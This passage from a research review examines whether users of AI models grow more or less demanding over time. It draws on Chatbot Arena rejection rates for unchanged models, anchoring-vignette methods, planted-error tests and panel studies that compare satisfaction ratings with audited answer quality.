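Chen and colleagues ran the main analysis in 28 ways. The rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month and was statistically significant in all but one analysis, which used a small subset of frequently repeated prompts. The table gives the most informative results.

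| Possible cause | Votes or adjustment | Rise in rejections, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder requests | Adjusted for language, code, math and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| Harder requests | Only easy, single-turn requests in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in how providers ran the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
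| Changes in how providers ran the models | Only models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only the trend between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Changes to the website | Only the trend between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| A few very active voters | Without the most active 1% | 1.65 |

Harder requests are the most serious of these alternative explanations, because the public log has no text. It does include difficulty labels, which one language model assigned to all the prompts using the same written criteria, but such labels can be unreliable. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a post from LMArena, the site's later operator, reports that Llama 3 70B, which had been labeling Arena's prompts, recognized only 49% of the hard ones in a test. If the labels in the 2024 log miss as many, some requests labeled easy were hard, and adjusting for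 the labels removes only part of the effect of harder requests.

Even so, changes in the requests would have to matter much more than they appear to in order to explain the whole rise. Adjusting for the labels, the length of the prompt and whether the conversation continued lowers the estimate from 1.71 to 1.57. If that captured only a third of the true effect, a full adjustment would still leave about 1.3. Chen and colleagues also calculated how much unrecorded features of the requests would have to matter to bring the rise to zero, assuming they relate to the trend in the same proportion as the recorded ones. All features together would have to explain 23% of the variation in votes, while the recorded ones explain 2%. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because a request's full text contains much more information than a handful of labels.

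Providers can also change how they run a model without changing the model itself, such as by adding hidden instructions or limiting answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by tracking the length of each model's answers over time. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed a strict test of stability. Rejections of pairs in which both models passed rose by 1.16 points a month, so changes in how providers ran the models may account for some of the 1.71-point rise. But these models also appeared in different months and against different opponents, which could explain the gap too.

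Chen and colleagues used the public history of the website's code to test whether changes to the site affected rejection rates. The code for the voting page changed 56 times, and eleven of those changes were substantial. Rejection rates moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the eleven larger changes, and by the same amount at 36 dates with no major change. Visitors may not have seen the new page on the day its code changed, but the rise also continued between changes.

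Some changes in the data were too abrupt to reflect a gradual shift in standards. On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. A sudden influx of different voters or requests is a more likely cause. Leaving out that week lowers the monthly rise to 1.56. Rejections had also jumped by 5.0 points in May 2024, when GPT-4o first appeared on the site, but they fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April.

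Careless voting is harder to test for. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that open sites like Arena don't reward people for voting carefully, and that individual careless votes are difficult to detect. Bored voters who clicked "both are bad" without reading would raise the rejection rate but leave the ranking of models unchanged, as a higher threshold would. Boredom could explain some of the rise among returning voters, but it can't easily explain why newcomers became harsher on their first vote.

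### Correcting for the drift with frozen models

If voters become harsher toward all models at once, the change can be measured on some models and subtracted from the results of others. Chen and colleagues tested this on the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they

1. set aside every pair that included it;
2. estimated from the remaining frozen pairs how much harsher voters were in each calendar month;
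3. subtracted those monthly amounts from the verdicts on the model's own pairs;
4. measured the trend that was left.

Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and seventeen of the eighteen models had a significant rise. A company that tracked any one of those seventeen on its own would have concluded that the model was getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but can be inaccurate for a particular model.

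The method would work equally well if standards were falling. Suppose users reject 20% of a live assistant's answers in January and 17% in June, so the assistant appears to have improved by 3 points. Over the same months, the rejection rate for a set of frozen models falls from 30% to 26%. The frozen models can't have improved, so users must have become more lenient or started asking for easier things. Subtracting this 4-point fall from the assistant's apparent 3-point improvement leaves it 1 point worse than in January.

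The correction removes anything that affects all the models, including a shift toward harder requests, so its success doesn't prove that the drift came from the voters. Using saved questions with their answers would keep the requests fixed as well as the models. Subtracting the same number of points from every model also assumes that strong and weak models face the same drift. This was roughly true on Arena, where the rise was 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third.

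Chen and colleagues advise platforms to publish raw figures alongside corrected ones, because if people really need more from AI than they used to, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that. They also suggest asking voters two separate questions every time: which answer is better, and whether each is acceptable. They warn developers who train models on human ratings that "acceptable" meant something different in 2023 than in 2024.

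### Whether other users would behave the same way

Arena's voters didn't pick the stronger model more often in 2024, which is weak evidence that they raised their thresholds rather than started looking more closely. Voters who caught more factual errors should have picked the stronger model more often, and they had clear room to catch more. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students spend three to five minutes on each of 160 comparisons, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with ordinary voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

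The frozen-pair results stop in August 2024, and the rejection rate on Arena has since fallen. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) uses Arena's own data to report rejection rates for contests between the top 25 models. The rate was roughly 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It fell to about 12% after the first of them, OpenAI's o1, and then to about 9%. Because the top 25 changes over time, better models could explain the whole decline. Lower standards would also reduce rejections, and only verdicts on frozen models could separate the two explanations. Gostev thinks expectations have shifted and people now ask much harder questions, which would mean that the models improved faster than users' demands grew.

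As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the study or a replication. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026) covered the study in November, but wrongly reported that voters had stopped telling better answers from worse ones. A partial replication is possible with the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released, which include the votes and the full text. They cover only April to July 2025, and the site was redesigned partway through. The new version lets people continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that are given the earlier answers, so a replication should use only the first vote in each session, about 70% of the total.

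It is also unclear whether the result applies to people outside Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected most of its voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out the latest models. The larger group of people who use a single assistant for work or school differ from them in several ways that could keep standards from rising, or even lower them:

- They see one answer at a time. When two answers disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and the disagreement prompts the reader to check. A single fluent answer has no such warning attached.
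- They know which assistant they are using. Trust built up over months can make its answers seem better, whereas Arena hides the models' names.
- Rejecting an answer costs them something. An Arena voter clicks a button and moves on, but someone with a report due has to fix the answer, ask again or write it without help.
- They may not know what else is available. In the interviews by Zeithaml and colleagues, customers tolerated worse service when they had few alternatives.

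The best reason to expect similar behavior is that newcomers to Arena were harsher from their first vote. Their standards had risen elsewhere, possibly while they used one ordinary assistant that kept improving. But people who seek out a comparison site may already be dissatisfied with their assistant, while those who have grown comfortable with theirs have little reason to visit. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues propose giving some people a stronger AI and others a weaker one for the same tasks, having everyone rate the same saved answers, and testing them again later to see whether any difference lasts.

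## Asking users to rate the same fixed answers again

On Chatbot Arena the models stayed the same, but voters kept typing new questions. A researcher can hold the questions fixed too by saving a question with its answer and asking the same people to rate the answer again months later. If their rating of this *fixed reference answer* rises from 3 in January to 4 in June, they must be reading it or judging it differently, because the answer hasn't changed.

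Survey researchers use a similar device to find out what people mean by their ratings. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party in an election widely seen as free and fair. Everyone also rated five *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people who lacked clean drinking water. The people ranged from a woman whose candidate was about to win an election to a man who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Because the descriptions were the same for everyone, the ratings showed how differently people used the scale. The Chinese respondents called a lower level of influence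 "some say" than the Mexicans did. Measured against the vignettes, the Mexicans had more say, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below the man who suffered in silence.

King and colleagues had an independent measure of eyesight, an eye chart test, but none of political influence. In surveys of China and Slovakia, people's uncorrected answers about their vision differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between the countries. After correction with vignettes, vision was 0.46 standard deviations worse in China, and it was also worse there on the eye chart test.

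In a study of an assistant, saved answers can replace the invented people, and users can rate a recent answer from their own work instead of assessing themselves. Experts can grade the saved answers beforehand, so the researcher knows their order of quality without relying on users' ratings.

### Placing a user's own answer among the references

Suppose experts have graded three references as poor, fair and good. A user rates them *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, and rates their own recent answer *y*. King and colleagues' recoding drops the number *y* and keeps only its position among the references:

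| Rating of the user's own answer | Position |
|---|---|
| *y* < *z*₁ (below the poor reference) | 1 |
| *y* = *z*₁ | 2 |
| *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂ | 3 |
| *y* = *z*₂ (level with the fair reference) | 4 |
| *z*₂ < *y* < *z*₃ | 5 |
| *y* = *z*₃ | 6 |
| *y* > *z*₃ (above the good reference) | 7 |

In general, *J* references give 2*J* + 1 positions. Here is one user at two dates, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | Own answer | Poor reference | Fair reference | Good reference | Position |
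|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Month 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The user now rates the poor and fair references a point higher than before, so they have become easier to satisfy, but a satisfaction survey would record a 4 both times and report no change. The assistant's answers to the user have slipped from better than the fair reference to level with it, perhaps because the assistant got worse or the tasks got harder, and the more generous ratings hid the decline. The change in the reference ratings measures drift, and the change in where the user's own answers rank against the references measures how the quality of those answers has changed.

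King and colleagues also describe a simplified version for continuous ratings. If the poor reference counts as 0 and the good one as 1, the user's own answer lies at (*y* − *z*₁)/(*z*₃ − *z*₁), which falls from 0.67 to 0.50 in the example. This assumes equal steps between ratings, which the seven positions don't require.

Ties between references make the position of the user's own answer ambiguous. If the user had rated the references 4, 4 and 5 in month 6, their own answer could be in position 2, 3 or 4. Such ties can be common. In *anchors*, Wand, King and Lau report that 233 of the 3,500 people in their survey on political freedom gave all six vignettes the same rating. Only 773 gave at least two different ratings and put no vignettes in the wrong order. Some ties were inevitable because the scale had only five steps. The researchers' order was also debatable, and swapping two pairs of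 vignettes raised the count from 773 to 1,246.

Wand and colleagues describe several ways to handle such cases, including dropping them, spreading each one evenly over its possible positions, or predicting the position from the person's other characteristics. Dropping them would be a mistake in a study of drift. Someone who told three graded answers apart in January and gives them all a 4 in June may have stopped reading closely, and the study is designed to detect such users.

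### How much ratings change by chance

A shift of a point or so in a single user's ratings proves very little. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, had patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate sixteen vignettes about quality of life, then rate them again three to six months later. Average ratings changed significantly for only three of the sixteen, but individual patients were inconsistent. Their changes had a standard deviation of about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and agreement between the two occasions ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

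If assistant users are equally inconsistent, each reference rating will change by about 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale by chance. The average of three references will then change by about 0.46 (0.8/√3), assuming the errors are independent. The ratings of the user in the example moved by 0.67 on average, and about one in seven users with unchanged standards would show a change at least that large in either direction. Change is much easier to measure in a group, and about 170 users would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of a tenth of a step.

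Topp and colleagues concluded that vignettes might not be suitable for studying changes in patients' standards. They had chosen patients whose health was likely to change, because standards are thought to change when health does. The averages barely changed, which could mean that the patients' standards stayed the same or that the vignettes missed a change.

*Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2018) was more encouraging. It followed 169 people with rheumatoid arthritis through a change of treatment. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average ratings of three vignettes rose by 0.02 to 0.04, while their ratings of their own health rose by 0.13, so the vignette ratings were stable enough for the improvement to be clear. But Ward and colleagues had first excluded 26 people who rated the mild vignette as less healthy than the severe one.

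### What the comparison assumes

The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people judge the references by the same standard as their own case. A user violates it by accepting a clumsy sentence in their own email but marking it down in a rating task. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a reference the same way, apart from random error. It fails if a lawyer sees a flaw in a saved contract that a student can't see.

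Response consistency and vignette equivalence have both done poorly in tests. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2011), in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, had people describe and rate their own health, and later showed them their own descriptions as vignettes. The results supported response consistency for sleep. For mobility, concentration, breathing and mood, either response consistency failed or the test's additional assumptions did. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, rejected both assumptions for physical and cognitive functioning among older people in England, although a less demanding test didn't reject response consistency for cognition. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, which covered eight African and Asian countries, found that both assumptions failed between countries, but that vignette equivalence held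 within some.

These failures matter less for drift, because a drift study compares each user's ratings with their own earlier ratings. If a user marks references lower than their own answers, the gap cancels out as long as it stays the same, for example at half a point in both months.

The gap could easily change, however. A user who has grown used to the assistant may skim its answers at work but still read the references carefully because a researcher asked them to. Their ratings of the work answers would then rise while their reference ratings stayed the same, and researchers using this method would conclude that the assistant had improved. They would have some warning if users spent less time per word on the work answers but not on the references. Independent grading of the work answers would be better, since it would show whether they had really improved.

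Researchers could also adapt Kapteyn and colleagues' test. A week after a user rates an answer they received in their own work, the researcher changes the names in it and presents it as an answer from someone else's work. If the user rates it differently, they are applying one standard to their own answers and another to other people's. Repeating the test in each round would show whether the gap between the two standards is growing. However, people will often recognize their own requests.

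### Memory, dated answers and unfamiliar topics

People may judge a reference differently the second time they see it. Paccagnella and Guidolin (2023), in *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data*, studied satisfaction with online banking in Italy. One vignette described Marine, who had to phone the call center to find last month's card expenses. Among people who had rated the same vignettes four months earlier, 47% judged Marine dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, compared with 37% of newcomers. People who stay in a survey may differ from those who have just joined, so repetition may not explain the difference. But if repetition does make people harsher, it would hide a fall in their standards.

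Researchers can avoid asking anyone to rate the same answer twice by using two sets of reference answers, A and B. Half the users, chosen at random, rate A in January and B in June, while the others do the reverse. If users rate B higher than A by *d* points, the average change is drift + *d* in the first group and drift − *d* in the second. Averaging the two changes cancels *d* and leaves the drift.

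The order of the questions matters too. In the Italian survey, 41% of newcomers who rated the vignettes first were very satisfied with their own bank's website, compared with 35% of those who rated the website first. King and colleagues recommend asking about the person's own case first, but *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (Hopkins and King, 2010) favors starting with the vignettes, because respondents learn from them what the question means. A drift study should probably ask about the user's own answer first, so that the references can't influence that rating, and should keep the same order every time. It shouldn't ask users directly whether their own answer is better than a reference, because Hopkins and King found that such questions produced inconsistent and less informative responses.

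Users may also rate an old answer lower because its facts are out of date or its layout looks odd to someone used to a newer assistant. Researchers can avoid outdated facts by using questions about grammar or arithmetic, where the correct answers don't change. To measure the effect of a dated style, they can show half the users the same content in the current style. A dated style should lower ratings, so if ratings rise anyway, the evidence that users' standards have fallen is stronger.

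Users also need to care about the topic of the answers they rate. When Topp and colleagues pretested their vignettes, people found it harder to identify with patients whose problems they had never had, and were less likely to use the scale in the same way. A programmer may rate a saved wedding speech generously because its quality doesn't affect them. It would help to draw most reference answers from each user's own kind of work, and to include a few that everyone rates so that the groups can be compared.

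### Separating threshold from scrutiny with planted errors

The planted-error test described earlier, in which users name the flaw only after accepting or rejecting the answer, also works with references. Let *n* be the share of users who notice the error, *t* the share of those who accept the answer anyway, and *u* the share who accept it among those who miss the error. Then

share accepting = *n* × *t* + (1 − *n*) × *u*.

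| | Notice the error (*n*) | Accept it anyway (*t*) | Accept if they miss it (*u*) | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 60% | 20% | 90% | 48% |
| Month 6, less scrutiny | 40% | 20% | 90% | 62% |
| Month 6, lower threshold | 60% | 43% | 90% | 62% |

Acceptance rises by 14 points in both cases, but with less scrutiny fewer people can name the error, while with a lower threshold more people accept the answer despite naming the error. The table keeps *u* at 90% for simplicity. In practice, a lower threshold would raise *u* a little, which researchers can check by showing other users the same answer without the error.

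When scrutiny falls, the people who still notice errors are probably the most careful, and they may be stricter too. Users could then accept a smaller share of the errors they notice even though nobody's threshold had moved, so the analysis should follow the same users over time. Errors also vary in how easy they are to spot, which is another reason to swap two sets of answers between halves of the group. Detecting a small drop in noticing, such as from 60% to 55%, would take about 1,500 judgments at each date, or more if each user makes several.

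The severity of the errors also matters, because a user who starts accepting misspelled names but still rejects a wrong drug dose has lowered their standards only for errors that do little harm. Researchers should tell participants about the errors at the end so that nobody keeps believing them, but those participants then can't take the same test again.

### Other ways a rating can change its meaning

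Health researchers use the term *response shift* for a change in the meaning of a person's self-ratings. Topp and colleagues describe three forms. In *recalibration*, the person's internal standard moves, so the same health gets a different score. In *reprioritization*, they come to care about different things, and in *reconceptualization*, they change their idea of what good health is. Recalibration is the closest to standard-lowering drift. Reprioritization can also raise ratings. A user who starts caring about speed instead of tone may rate answers higher without tolerating any more factual errors, so it helps to ask about accuracy separately.

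Health researchers often measure recalibration with the *then-test*, in which patients look back after treatment and rate their earlier health again. If someone rated their health 60 before treatment and now says it was 45, the 15-point gap suggests that their standard has risen, but it could also be due to poor memory. Ward and colleagues note that people's judgments of how much they have changed depend heavily on how they feel when asked. In their study, 101 patients said their arthritis had improved, but only 60 had moved to a better category relative to the vignettes, partly because many were already in the mildest one. The correlation between the two measures was 0.19.

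The then-test should work better for assistants because the user can reread the old answer in the chat history instead of trying to remember it. But the user may now know how things turned out. For example, tax advice that seemed fine in January looks worse after the tax office has rejected the form.

Ratings can also rise because of social pressure. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labor market. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, average feedback scores there rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Freelancers can lose work over a bad score, so kindness may explain some of the rise. That motive should be weaker with an assistant, though some people are polite to software too. Users would have little reason to be polite when rating saved answers from an unnamed source.

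Standards can even change within a single sitting. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals grade a language model's outputs, mostly lists of the people, companies and other entities named in tweets. The graders needed criteria to judge the outputs but only worked out those criteria by judging them, which the researchers named *criteria drift*. Some added requirements when they saw a new kind of mistake. Two at first failed any list containing something that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. This second change is a small example of standards falling to fit what the model produces, although it may also have been a sensible correction to an overly strict rule.

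If the first ratings in a drift study come from people who are still deciding what they want, later changes may only show that they have made up their minds. A practice round before the first measurement would reduce this problem. One of the nine graders recommended looking at "at least 20 examples first". Another twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, so users shouldn't be able to see their old ratings.

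### Choosing the reference answers

The most useful reference answers are close to the user's acceptance threshold. In the threshold model, the half-point fall raised acceptance from 50% to 69% for answers at the threshold, but would raise it only from 98% to 99% for answers two standard deviations above it. A set of only brilliant and terrible answers would therefore miss most drift. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, but found that the first two or three gave much of the benefit if they were close to people's self-ratings.

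Users also have to be able to tell good reference answers from poor ones. If they rate a poor one as highly as a good one from the start, their ratings of it can't show whether their standards have changed, though they may indicate how carefully users check answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could distinguish known right answers from known wrong ones before using them to define the two ends of a five-point quality scale. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32.

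The analysis could follow *Rating the Raters* (2026), which fixed the scores of online comments on a hate speech scale derived from human ratings, then placed language models on that scale as raters. In a drift study, researchers could fix the scores of the reference answers at the experts' grades and estimate how lenient each user is each month. This would use all the ratings at once, without requiring every user to rate the same references.

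The wording of the questions has to stay the same. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), language models placed political actors on 21-point scales, first with only the ends of each scale named and then with full definitions. Their ratings moved by 1.79 points on average. One model moved Israel's Likud party from +4 to −3 on liberal democracy once the definition covered how a party uses power as well as whether it holds elections. People may react less strongly, but defining "acceptable" halfway through a study could still shift their ratings on its own. A detailed definition would also defeat the purpose, because users would apply the researcher's standard instead of their own. Asking "Would you use this answer as it is?" avoids both problems and measures the acceptance threshold more directly than a score does.

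Rating saved answers takes effort. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, note that written vignettes are complex and make surveys longer, and many assistant answers are longer than a vignette. Users who got bored and rushed through the saved answers would seem to have become less critical. With King and colleagues' statistical model, only a random part of the sample needs to rate the vignettes, and a study that follows people over time can include them in only some of its rounds. That is enough to estimate a group's average shift, but finding out which users changed requires repeated ratings from each user.

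## Panels that follow the same users over months

A panel study follows the same people through their own work, whereas saved reference answers show how people judge material that a researcher has chosen. About once a month, the researcher randomly samples the answers each participant received from the assistant and asks how satisfied the participant was with each one. Auditors grade the same answers without seeing the ratings. If satisfaction rises by more than the grades can explain, participants may have become easier to satisfy.

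### Separating satisfaction from quality

The simplest model for user *i* and an answer received at time *t* is

*S*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + β*Q*ᵢₜ + γ*t* + error,

where *S* is satisfaction and *Q* is audited quality, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The user effect αᵢ gives each person their own baseline, so generous and harsh raters can belong to the same panel. β is the extra satisfaction that comes with one more point of quality, and γ is the change in satisfaction over time for answers of the same quality.

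Suppose average satisfaction rises from 60 to 70 over a year, audited quality rises from 50 to 56, and β is 1. Better answers explain 6 of the 10 points, so γ is 4 points a year. Users now rate an answer 4 points higher than they rated an equally good one a year ago. Standard-lowering drift would produce this result, whether users lowered their acceptance threshold or checked answers less carefully.

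A positive γ can have other causes. The assistant may have become faster or friendlier, which auditors checking for correctness won't record. Users may also have started giving higher scores without accepting anything they would once have rejected, so researchers should add a survey question about whether users would use each answer as it is.

β can change over time too. If scrutiny falls, ratings should follow audited quality less closely, and β should fall as well. Adding a term for *Q* × *t* to the regression tests for this, provided that the auditors haven't become less accurate.

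### How noisy audits can look like drift

Suppose quality rises by 10 points over a year, the true β is 1, and nobody's standards change. Satisfaction then rises by 10 points, and a perfect audit would attribute the whole rise to better answers.

Real auditors make random mistakes. Suppose the true quality of a user's answers varies around its trend with a variance of 144 (a standard deviation of 12 points), and grading errors add a variance of 96. Satisfaction depends on the true quality but not on the errors, so it is less strongly related to the grades than to the true quality. The estimated β shrinks to 144/(144 + 96) = 0.6 times its true value.

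The errors cancel out in the averages, so the auditors still report a 10-point rise in quality. But with β at 0.6, the regression attributes only 6 points of the rise in satisfaction to quality and the other 4 to the passage of time, which shows up as drift when there was none.

In general, the false drift is (1 − λ) × β × the change in quality, where λ is the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences in quality. The table shows the results for λ = 0.6.

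| What happened over the year | Change in satisfaction | Drift found with a perfect audit | Drift found with a noisy audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rose 10 points, no drift | +10 | 0 | +4 |
| Quality stayed the same, 4 points of drift | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Quality fell 10 points, no drift | −10 | 0 | −4 |
| Quality fell 10 points, 4 points of drift | −6 | +4 | 0 |

The error makes drift look larger when an assistant is improving and smaller when it is getting worse. Recruiting more participants only makes the wrong estimate more precise, but grading each answer more than once reduces the error. Averaging two independent grades raises λ from 0.6 to 0.75 and cuts the false drift to 2.5 points, and averaging four cuts it to 1.4.

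Having two graders score each answer also lets the analyst correct the estimate. Once the analyst removes each user's average and the time trend, the correlation between the two sets of grades estimates λ. Dividing the shrunken β of 0.6 by a λ of 0.6 recovers the true value of 1. This works only if the two graders' errors are independent. LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so at least one grader should be a human expert.

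Ratings of saved reference answers provide a separate check. The quality of these answers doesn't change, so the regression can't mistake improvement for drift. If the regression finds 4 points of drift but the same users rate the reference answers as they did before, audit error is a likely explanation. However, users who skim answers at work but read carefully in surveys would produce the same pattern.

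### Experience, date and start date

Even a correct γ doesn't show why users changed. They may have changed because they had used the assistant for longer. The date may matter too, for example if news coverage of AI errors makes everyone more suspicious. And people who started in 2023 may differ from people who started in 2026, which researchers call a cohort effect. No statistical model can fully separate these three influences, because

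time since first use = current date − start date.

A user's start date never changes, so the user effect absorbs it. Every month that passes then adds a month of experience and moves the date forward by a month, and γ combines the two effects. Recruiting newcomers throughout the study adds information, but not enough. Let *e* be the effect of one more month of experience, *d* the effect of the date being a month later, and *c* the effect of having started a month later. Then

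- following the same users for a month measures *e* + *d*;
- comparing this month's newcomers with last month's, each in their first week, measures *d* + *c*;
- comparing users who started a month apart on the same day measures *e* − *c*.

The last of these equals the first minus the second, so it adds nothing new, and two measurements can't determine three unknowns.

In the Chatbot Arena results, rejections of unchanged models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month among returning voters, and by 1.25 points among newcomers for each month later they arrived. How much of the 1.90-point rise is due to experience on the site depends on what is assumed about arrival date, and the data fit three different assumptions equally well. If the arrival date itself made no difference, the calendar date would account for 1.25 points and experience for 0.65. If each month's arrivals were naturally 0.5 points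 more tolerant than the last, the figures would be 1.75 and 0.15. If they were 0.5 points harsher, the figures would be 0.75 and 1.15.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users of AI chat assistants, mostly from technology forums. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched from a competitor. The difference may reflect loyalty to a first tool, or people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have already left. Awan and colleagues recommend a panel of 6 to 12 months to distinguish real satisfaction from the departure of unhappy users.

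Panels can identify changes that don't follow a straight line. If everyone's ratings jump in the week of a model launch, however long they have used the assistant, the cause is tied to the date. If ratings dip in the third week of use for people who started in different months, the cause is tied to experience. Reference ratings can't separate experience from date, but they rule out improvement in the assistant itself, which is one effect of the date. Assigning start dates at random would make *c* zero on average, but that requires an experiment.

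### What repeated ratings have shown so far

Several studies have asked the same people to rate an assistant repeatedly, but they analyzed the ratings without a matching measure of answer quality. The largest is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and assigned each person to one. Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on qualities such as how engaging it was, giving 37,556 ratings of each quality.

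In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Because the model stayed the same, an update can't explain either trend. The convergence resembles the result of the canister experiment, in which people judged a weight relative to the weights they were used to. People given a cold chatbot may have come to expect less warmth. If so, their standards fell slightly, but only for how engaging a chatbot should be.

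Helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold versions didn't converge in this way. But compared with ratings from people who discussed government policy, ratings from people who discussed emotional and personal topics fell by 0.28 points a session, or about 5 points over the month. These people may have become harder to satisfy, or the chatbot may have run out of useful things to say about their problems. An audit of early and late conversations could have distinguished these explanations.

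In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that ratings rose over a shorter period. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another knew the participant's answers to a survey, and a third had no personal information. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points a session in all three groups, while ratings of the appropriateness of its answers stayed flat.

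The rise in the third group is the most informative, because that chatbot couldn't learn about its users from one day to the next. Its answers could still have improved if people learned to ask better questions. Each day also had its own topic, such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better. Akbulut and colleagues modeled ratings using session number and chatbot type, without a measure of advice quality, so their results can't distinguish better advice from more lenient users. A general shift toward leniency is a less convincing explanation, because it should also have raised the ratings of appropriateness.

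The study included a task that could be adapted to measure drift directly. After the fifth session, participants had to suggest new uses for a household object, and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. The number of impossible suggestions people accepted didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Everyone did the task only once, at the same point, so the result can't show change over time. A study could test whether people become more willing to accept bad suggestions by giving the task to a random half of participants after the first session and to the rest after the fifth.

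*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial in 2025 in which 26 people used a fitness app with an AI coach and 28 used a version without AI. Usability scores fell by 11.6 points out of 100 with the coach and by 4.7 without it. Ratings of the advice and the overall experience fell by 0.4 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The researchers ran no significance tests on the survey data. Everyone gave their first ratings just after an hour-long session in which a researcher had helped them set up the app, so early enthusiasm could explain much of the decline, especially as it occurred in both groups.

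Jörke and colleagues tested the coach's safety filters before the trial, but that doesn't show whether the coach's advice was as good in the fourth week as in the first. One user complained that "it says the same thing every time". An auditor who graded each message separately would miss this, because a tip can be sound each time and still be useless by the tenth. The auditor would report steady quality, and the users' justified annoyance would show up in the regression as rising standards. Auditors in a panel study should therefore see what the assistant has already told the user.

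*DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026), a developer's study of its own clinical assistant, found no trend in users' ratings. It enrolled 29 doctors and medical students in Portugal, who rated the assistant on five working days. The average rating for saving time was 4.26 out of 5 on the first day and 4.33 on the fifth, but the number of people responding fell from 27 to 12. The test for a trend used only the 10 people who responded every day. A before-and-after comparison of ten people can reliably detect only a shift about as large as the standard deviation of individual changes, and ratings that start above 4 have little room to rise. The assistant had scored well on a separate medical benchmark, but nobody checked the answers participants received. The steady ratings could mean that neither the answers nor the participants' standards changed, or that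 the answers got worse and the participants became more tolerant. Corga da Silva and colleagues call for independent checks of accuracy in future studies.

An audit is even more necessary when an assistant learns about its users. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used an emotional support companion for 14 days, in 1,093 sessions. Their ratings of its helpfulness rose while their typed messages became shorter. The companion was storing their personal histories and corrections, so it may have needed less explanation and given better support. People might also have been putting in less effort and expecting less. The quality of support probably changed over the 14 days, and ratings alone can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of time.

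The timing of a rating also affects the result. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated answers from their own chats, then rated them again an average of 44 hours later, when a related email arrived. Trust changed for 40 of the 71 answers with both ratings, and fell for 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. If a panel asked for ratings right after each chat in January but a few days after each chat in June, satisfaction could fall for this reason alone. Asking at both points in every round would be better, because a user who has become less careful may be just as pleased at first but disappointed more often later.

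### Which comes first, heavy use or leniency

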